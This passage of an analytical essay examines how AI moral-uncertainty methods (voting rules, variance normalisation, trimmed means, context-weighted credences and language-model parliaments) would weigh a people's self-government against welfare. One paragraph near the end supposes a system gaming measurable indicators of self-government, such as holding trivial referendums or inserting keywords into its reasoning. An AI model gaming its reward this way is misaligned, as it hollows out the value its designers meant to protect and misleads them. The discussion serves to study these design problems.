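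The programs acted in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. A trolley moves towards X people. The program can divert it onto another track by standing on a switch or, in some versions, stop it by pushing a large man in front of it. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while the deontological theory counts only harm that the program causes.

Under their first rule, *Nash voting*, each theory has a voting agent with the same budget of votes for a whole episode. At every step, the agents spend votes for or against each action. The program multiplies each agent's votes by the credence in its theory and takes the action with the highest total. The agents learn voting tactics by competing with each other. The second rule, *variance voting*, involves no tactics. The program applies variance normalization to its estimates of each action's long-run value, averaging each theory's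 variance over the states the program encounters.

| Test | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|
| More people in the trolley's path | No effect on a single decision, which the theory with more credence always wins | Favours the switch more strongly |
| A compromise option | Almost never wins | Wins when the credences are close |
| A disastrous option that both theories rank last | No effect | Shifts some decisions towards doing nothing |

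The compromise in the second test was to divert the trolley onto a track with two people. Under utilitarianism, pushing the man is worth −1, diverting the trolley −2, and doing nothing −X, where X is the number of people in the trolley's path. Under deontology, the values are −4, −1 and 0. When X is 10, a weighted sum selects the compromise whenever the weight on deontology is between one third and eight times the weight on utilitarianism. Under Nash voting, the agent for the more probable theory can always outvote the other, so it has no reason to accept a second-best option. The compromise occasionally won when Ecoffet and Lehman trained each agent against opponents whose theory was unknown to it.

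In the third test, the program could also cause a "doomsday", worth −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. It never did, but the option increased the variance of utilitarianism more than that of deontology, which reduced utilitarianism's influence on the program's other choices. If there were always ten people on the track, the credence in deontology needed to prevent the switch would fall from 0.5 to about 0.23. In the Handover case, an unlikely catastrophe in the prior strengthened self-authorship in the same way.

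Nash voting is less promising for a holistic theory with a credence of 0.1. Suppose the choice between Keep and Hand over comes up in an episode with 19 ordinary decisions. If the authorship agent spends its whole budget on Keep, the vote for Keep is 0.1 of a budget. The welfare agent can beat this by spending a little over a ninth of its own budget on Hand over, and it then wins the other 19 decisions unopposed. Keep wins only if the welfare agent doesn't anticipate the contest and, for example, spreads its votes evenly over all 20 decisions, which puts only 0.045 of a budget on Hand over.

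These worlds are tiny, and Ecoffet and Lehman chose the few numbers that serve as the theories' rewards. They say that a realistic version would need classifiers that detect morally relevant events, such as bodily harm, people's emotional responses and violations of law. For a holistic theory, someone would have to build a classifier that detects when a people has stopped governing itself.

### Variance voting as a fixed weighted sum

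Variance voting can amount to writing a weight for self-authorship into the objective. Ecoffet and Lehman show that, if the standard deviations stay constant, it is equivalent to training on a single reward in which each theory's reward has a fixed weight equal to its credence divided by its standard deviation.

Let c be credence and σ standard deviation, with H for the holistic self-authorship theory and W for the welfare theory. The combined reward is

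(c_W / σ_W) × welfare + (c_H / σ_H) × authorship.

Dividing everything by the first weight doesn't change which option wins, so the system maximizes

welfare + λ × authorship, where λ = (c_H × σ_W) / (c_W × σ_H).

When authorship was at stake in 1% of decisions and welfare in all of them, the standard deviations were 0.05 and 0.5. With credences of 0.1 and 0.9,

λ = (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.05) = 1.11.

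A designer could write "welfare plus 1.11 times authorship" by hand, without using a method for moral uncertainty, and her system would make the same choice in every decision as one that uses variance voting with fixed credences. That method therefore still puts a fixed weight on a disputed good, so it fails as a remedy if the point was to avoid such a weight.

Unlike a weight chosen by hand, λ comes from a formula that determines how it changes when the assumptions change. Someone who thinks that 1.11 is too low must argue that the credence is too low, that authorship is at stake less often than the designer assumed, or that equal variance is the wrong standard. Raising the credence to 0.2 raises λ to 2.5. If authorship is at stake in 4% of decisions, λ at the original credence falls to about 0.56.

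Revising the credences is also technically easy. Ecoffet and Lehman supplied them to the program as an input and trained it on many different values, so a designer could change them later without retraining. However, she could do the same with a hand-chosen weight. A credence has a better explanation than such a weight, but the two would differ in practice only if there were a rule for which arguments or evidence should change the credences, and by how much. Ecoffet and Lehman fix the credences in advance and leave programs that revise their own credences to future research.

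The equivalence also requires the standard deviations to stay constant. In Ecoffet and Lehman's method, they vary with the program's behavior, because the method calculates them by averaging over the states the program encounters. This can cause problems when a decision is permanent.

Suppose there are 100 periods, and the system chooses between Keep and Hand over in each one until it hands over. Each period of self-government is worth 1 unit of authorship, and each period of automated rule is worth 1 unit of welfare. After a handover, each remaining period also includes an ordinary decision in which the worse option produces 1 unit less welfare and neither option affects authorship. The credence in self-authorship is 0.1.

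- If the system hands over at once, only one of its 100 decisions affects authorship. The weight on authorship is 1.11, and the rule recommends Keep.
- If the system always chooses Keep, every decision affects authorship as much as welfare. The weight on authorship is 0.11, and the rule recommends Hand over.

The rule always selects whichever of these two policies the system isn't following. Ecoffet and Lehman report that the variances stabilized in their experiments, but they also give an example in which they cannot. A designer could avoid this loop by using a fixed prior over decisions, as MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord propose, because the prior doesn't depend on what the system does.

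### Rules that keep improbable theories from taking over

Other researchers have worried more about theories having too much influence. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2024) imagine a firefighting robot in a burning building with time to search only one room. One person has collapsed in the room on the right, and there is a 50% chance that four people are in the room on the left. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in a utilitarian theory, which assigns −1 to choosing the left room and −2 to choosing the right. It has a credence of 0.01 in a deontological theory, which assigns −10,000 to the left and −1,000 to the right. Expected choice-worthiness is about −101 for the left room and −12 for the right, so the robot goes right, as the deontological theory favors.

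Szabo and colleagues prove that, on their definition, expected choice-worthiness is maximally vulnerable to fanaticism. They propose replacing it with either a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme evaluations before averaging, or the weighted median, which they prove is not fanatical at all.

Neither the median nor a trimmed mean gives much weight to a holistic theory with little credence. In the Handover case with a credence of 0.1, the median value of each option is its value on the welfare theory, so Hand over wins however large S is. A trimmed mean that drops 5% of the credence at each end leaves the self-authorship theory with half of its credence. In the community of 1,000, Keep then wins only if S is above 170 good lives, compared with 90 without trimming. Dropping 10% at each end removes the theory's influence.

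The same rules would help a holistic theory that the system thinks is probably true. With a credence of 0.99 in self-authorship, plain expected choice-worthiness still favoured Hand over when the population was large enough. The median and a mean trimmed by 5% both favour Keep in every population, because they ignore the welfare theory's remaining 1%. These rules therefore remove swamping by treating low credence as no credence, which is what holists were trying to escape.

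The trimmed mean and the median also need more information than expected choice-worthiness does, because they compare the values themselves across theories, not only the differences between options. Szabo and colleagues therefore assume that every theory's numbers are already on one scale with a common zero.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes a system that ranks moral theories by priority instead of giving them numerical weights. A higher-ranked theory has lexical priority over a lower-ranked one, and a separate procedure decides between theories of equal rank. In the paper's running example, the best plan is to steal insulin under a utilitarian theory and to wait under an absolutist one. In the Handover case, unless the two theories rank equally, self-authorship either overrides welfare or only breaks ties.

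### Credences that change with the situation

All these systems give a theory the same credence whichever option they are evaluating. Szabo and Modgil (2025) question this in *Accounting for Context*. People usually report their moral views about simple invented cases in which every consequence is known, while a real system may be unable to predict the consequences that a theory relies on.

Szabo and Modgil return to the firefighting robot, now in a hospital in a country under blockade. The left room contains insulin that could keep dozens of patients alive if the blockade lasts, and the right room contains an unconscious patient who will die without help. The robot doesn't have the time or computing power to predict reliably how long the blockade will last, so Szabo and Modgil would lower its credence in utilitarianism when it evaluates the left room. They discuss other reasons for adjusting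 credences. Rules deserve less trust in situations their writers didn't foresee, such as an ambulance arriving at a park that bans vehicles. A new option can also make a heroic act no longer required.

The main formula multiplies each theory's credence by a number between 0 and 1 for how reliable the theory is about a given option in a given context, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Because this happens separately for each option, a theory can have one credence when the robot evaluates the left room and another when it evaluates the right.

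Suppose the robot has a credence of 0.6 in act utilitarianism, which evaluates each act by its consequences, and 0.4 in two-level utilitarianism, which uses rules where it has them and calculates consequences elsewhere. Both theories rank the left room higher. The robot's calculations are unreliable, so Szabo and Modgil give them a reliability of 0.1. But the two-level theory has a rule about saving lives that covers the right room, and its evaluation of that room has a reliability of 1.

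| | Credence for the left room | Value of the left room | Credence for the right room | Value of the right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Expected choice-worthiness | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

The robot goes to the room on the right, although both theories rank the room on the left above it. This violates the *weak Pareto principle*, which requires a method to rank one option above another if every theory does. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of methods, including expected choice-worthiness, can violate this principle.

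They do not regard this as a fault, and compare it with Simpson's paradox, a statistical effect that appeared in admissions to the University of California, Berkeley. Women were admitted at a higher rate than men in each department but at a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that rejected most applicants.

The comparison explains how the result arises, but it doesn't give the robot a reason to act on the result. An overall admission rate accurately describes what happened to the applicants, but the robot has to choose a room, and no theory in which it has any credence recommends the right-hand one. The better remedy is to treat an unreliable forecast as uncertainty about the facts. If the blockade may end soon, the insulin is worth less, and the two-level theory's value for the left-hand room might fall from 4 to 2. The theory would then rank the right-hand room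 higher, and the robot could go there without violating the principle.

Context-dependent credences might seem to help holism, because the welfare effects of permanently ending self-government are very hard to predict. Suppose the welfare theory has a reliability of 0.1 about Hand over and 1 about Keep. Its credence for Hand over then falls from an initial 0.9 to about 0.47, so Hand over scores 4.7 instead of 9. Keep then wins if S is above 47 good lives, rather than above 90.

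Yet this advantage depends on an arbitrary choice of zero. So far the welfare theory has given Keep a value of 0 and Hand over a value of 10. We could equally count all the good lives in the community, making the values 1,000 and 1,010. With constant credences, this adds the same amount to both options' scores, so the comparison between them doesn't change. With the adjusted credences, Keep scores at least 0.9 × 1,000 = 900, and Hand over scores 0.47 × 1,010, or about 475. Keep therefore wins even if self-authorship has no value.

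Baum and Slavkovik's formula for uncertainty avoids both problems. It assigns a joint probability to each combination of a context and a theory, so a theory can be more probable in some contexts than in others. But the probabilities are the same for every option, so the choice of zero makes no difference. If the left room scores higher than the alternative under every theory in every context, its sum is also higher.

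### Language models as delegates

A reward function needs numbers for every event that matters, whereas language models can evaluate a proposal written in ordinary words, so they are natural candidates for the delegates in a moral parliament. In *Automated Parliaments*, Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler (2023) designed a parliament of language models for moral questions, with delegates for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics (which judges acts by the character they express).

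Each delegate consists of three models. A generator writes an answer that fits the delegate's theory. A modifier edits the other delegates' answers to bring them closer to its delegate's theory while keeping them acceptable to those delegates. An evaluator gives every answer a score from 0 to 1. Once each answer has passed through all the modifiers, the system multiplies the scores by the credences and chooses the answer with the highest total.

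Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the evaluators. They scored 40 questions and answers by hand for each theory, showed these to Claude, Bard and ChatGPT as examples, and asked for scores on 20 more. They then added up the squared differences between the models' scores and their own.

| Model | Error with one score for all three theories | Error with a score for each theory |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 4.60 | 2.98 |
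| Bard | 12.23 | 3.39 |
| ChatGPT | 10.6 | 3.78 |

The average reduction in error was 57%, but the comparison was uneven. The models that gave a single score had seen no examples, and one number can't match three different ones. For example, the human scores for an answer that condemns harmless lies were 1, 0.1 and 0.8, so even the best single score would have an error of 0.45. The test suggests that models can imitate the researchers' scores for familiar theories, but it does not show whether delegates would reach good compromises.

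The final step of this parliament is a weighted sum, like expected choice-worthiness, except that scores can't go above 1. This limits swamping, since even a trillion people can't raise the score for Hand over past that cap. But the result depends heavily on how widely an evaluator spreads its scores. Suppose the authorship evaluator gives Keep 1 and Hand over 0. With a credence of 0.1 in authorship and 0.9 in welfare, Keep wins if the welfare evaluator scores Hand over less than about 0.11 above Keep. If it gives Keep 0.45 and Hand over 0.55, the system recommends Keep, but if it gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the system recommends Hand over. Somebody would have to decide which pair correctly represents a 1% improvement in every life.

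A more recent project, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, uses a parliament to write a constitution, or set of principles, for an AI system instead of answering one question at a time. Its six delegates are a Kantian, a consequentialist, a contractualist, a virtue ethicist, a delegate for the Kyoto School of Japanese philosophy, and a "Cosmic Host" delegate. The Cosmic Host represents norms for coordinating with distant agents we can never contact. The project varied the Cosmic Host's voting weight from 0 to 90% and tested the resulting constitutions on 30 dilemmas, using models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

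*ecl pilled models write constitutions for asi* describes how each delegate proposed an amendment to every clause of a 37-clause draft constitution. A further step combined the amendments into one text, using a credence of either 10% or 90% in the Cosmic Host's view. A credence used in this way is hard to audit. Anyone can check that a theory with a credence of 0.1 has the right weight in a weighted sum, but it is much less clear what a tenth of the influence over a constitution's wording would look like.

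Some evidence suggests that deliberation among models could work against holism. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports that after six rounds of discussion, groups of identical models were more approving than a single model of breaking moral norms to achieve a utilitarian result. These groups didn't contain delegates with opposing theories, so the result may not apply to a parliament. But a holistic delegate's arguments might lose influence in discussion for reasons unrelated to the credence in its theory.

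A delegate must also keep to its theory. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) investigates whether a model can apply an assigned ethical stance consistently when a dilemma is reworded but the underlying conflict stays the same. A self-authorship delegate would need a similar test, using pairs of cases that differ only in the name of the institution or the size of the welfare gain. If the delegate objected to an automated parliament but accepted an "advisory system" with the same powers, its vote would depend on the institution's name.

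### Whether any of these systems includes a holistic theory

The trolley programs, the firefighting robots and the automated parliament include no theory that gives a civilization or an ecosystem value of its own. *MoralReason* (2025), which trains language models to reason within a chosen ethical framework, also uses utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, and leaves other frameworks to future work. The Kyoto School delegate may come closest to an exception, but the project varied the Cosmic Host's weight, so its results don't isolate the Kyoto School's contribution.

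Holistic ideas sometimes appear inside other theories. In sample answers from Ouwerx and colleagues, the deontologist objects to collecting natural specimens as a hobby because nature has "intrinsic value beyond human use". A parliament with a deontological delegate might therefore occasionally protect an ecosystem. But the designer wouldn't know how much weight the ecosystem had, because that would depend on how often the delegate included nature's value in its reasoning.

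Holistic value could also appear in developers' written principles. *time to think about asi constitutions* criticizes an early constitution from the AI company Anthropic for considering mainly human welfare and essentially ignoring animals and planetary ecology. That criticism may not apply to later documents. Including a sentence about protecting ecosystems would not amount to a credence in holism, since the reason for protecting them could be that people and animals need them.

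A developer who wanted a scoring function for self-authorship would need training data. Ouwerx and colleagues considered ETHICS, a large dataset of moral judgements, but its labels only mark whether something is acceptable, and their evaluators needed scores between 0 and 1. A holistic theory would also need examples that pair societies in which everyone fares equally well and only self-government differs. Without such pairs, if self-governing peoples in the data also live better, a model can fit the scores by tracking welfare and learn nothing about self-authorship.

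Surveys might supply the scores, but researchers would need to ask people directly, because language models seem to be poor substitutes for respondents. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) compares a model's civic and moral judgements in several languages with the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. The model's answers varied with the language, but this variation did not preserve the moral differences between countries. If views about the value of a people or a culture differ between countries, data generated by such a model could lose those differences.

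Measurable indicators, such as the share of laws that elected bodies pass, would be easier to use, but a system can game them. If it earns reward for every public vote, it could hold referendums on trivial matters while automated institutions set the budget. The reward in *MoralReason* depends partly on keywords in the model's reasoning, and a similar reward for holism could produce a model that mentions the community in every answer and then recommends whatever raises welfare. Welfare measures have these problems too, but a designer can check them against people's reports of how their lives are going. No such reports exist for how a civilization is doing apart from its members.

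### What the designer still decides

Baum and Slavkovik direct their main criticism at systems that combine many people's preferences to avoid taking sides in ethics. They argue that this only moves the moral choices elsewhere, since somebody must still decide who counts as a stakeholder, how to represent their views and which procedure to use. Putting theories in the place of people leaves the designer with similar decisions:

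- *The theories admitted.* *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) proposes a system that deliberates among many theories and cultural values but first excludes those that fall below a universal moral threshold. A designer who agreed with Regan that holism is a kind of fascism could exclude it at this stage, before it received any credence.
- *The credences.* Ecoffet and Lehman suggest taking them from the designer's own beliefs or from a survey of stakeholders. Weighting by reliability instead, as Yuan, Zhang and colleagues do in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, could be worse for a minority view. Their method combines several models' moral judgements and adjusts models that differ greatly from the consensus, and a lone holistic delegate would differ greatly from it.
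- *The prior over options.* Under variance voting, it determines the standard deviations and therefore the weight on self-authorship.
- *The aggregation rule.* A debate between models needs one too if somebody has to judge the result. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) makes the judge's ethical framework an explicit setting, so that researchers can study its effects. A utilitarian judge could hear a holistic argument in full and still give it no weight.
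- *The agenda.* Somebody decides which options the system compares and which decisions it takes together. In Nash voting, this includes the length of an episode, because the voting agents' budgets have to last until it ends.
- *The rule for revision.* Somebody decides what can change a credence, and who may change it.

Whether the remedy avoids hard-coding depends mostly on the choice of theories and the rule for revision. A theory that the designer leaves out has a credence of zero, and no later argument can raise it unless the revision rule allows new theories. A system that can add theories and change its credences in response to reasons would differ in kind from one with a fixed weight on authorship. It would also be harder to predict, since a persuasive but mistaken argument could change how it treats millions of people.

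Who may revise the credences is an especially awkward question for self-authorship. If only the designers can revise them, they control how much a people's self-government counts. If the people can, a majority that wants to hand over control can set the credence in self-authorship to zero and get the recommendation it wants. That may be acceptable, because the people would be deciding for themselves, but the number would no longer measure confidence in self-authorship.

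Baum and Slavkovik discuss a possible solution, Amartya Sen's *liberalism* condition, which requires that certain decisions belong to particular individuals regardless of the aggregate result. Sen proved that no procedure can always satisfy this condition together with other attractive ones, but Baum and Slavkovik think it remains important for machines. In their example, someone who objects to nudity should be able to have her own phone block such images, whatever other users think. They extend the idea to shared systems, in which a doctor or a democratic representative might have a veto. A people could have a similar veto over the end of its self-government.

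*KITA AI* (2026) describes a system with a compatible design, based on needs that United Nations stakeholders expressed to the United Nations University. Its language-model agents each have a demographic identity and an explicit ethical framework, and they debate a policy. If they disagree at the end, the system reports the disagreement as a finding and shows how each position would turn out under several value systems. In the Handover case, such a system could show the people that Hand over brings 10 good lives, that it is a serious loss under the self-authorship theory, and that the recommendation changes when S reaches 90. The people would then have to make the decision themselves.
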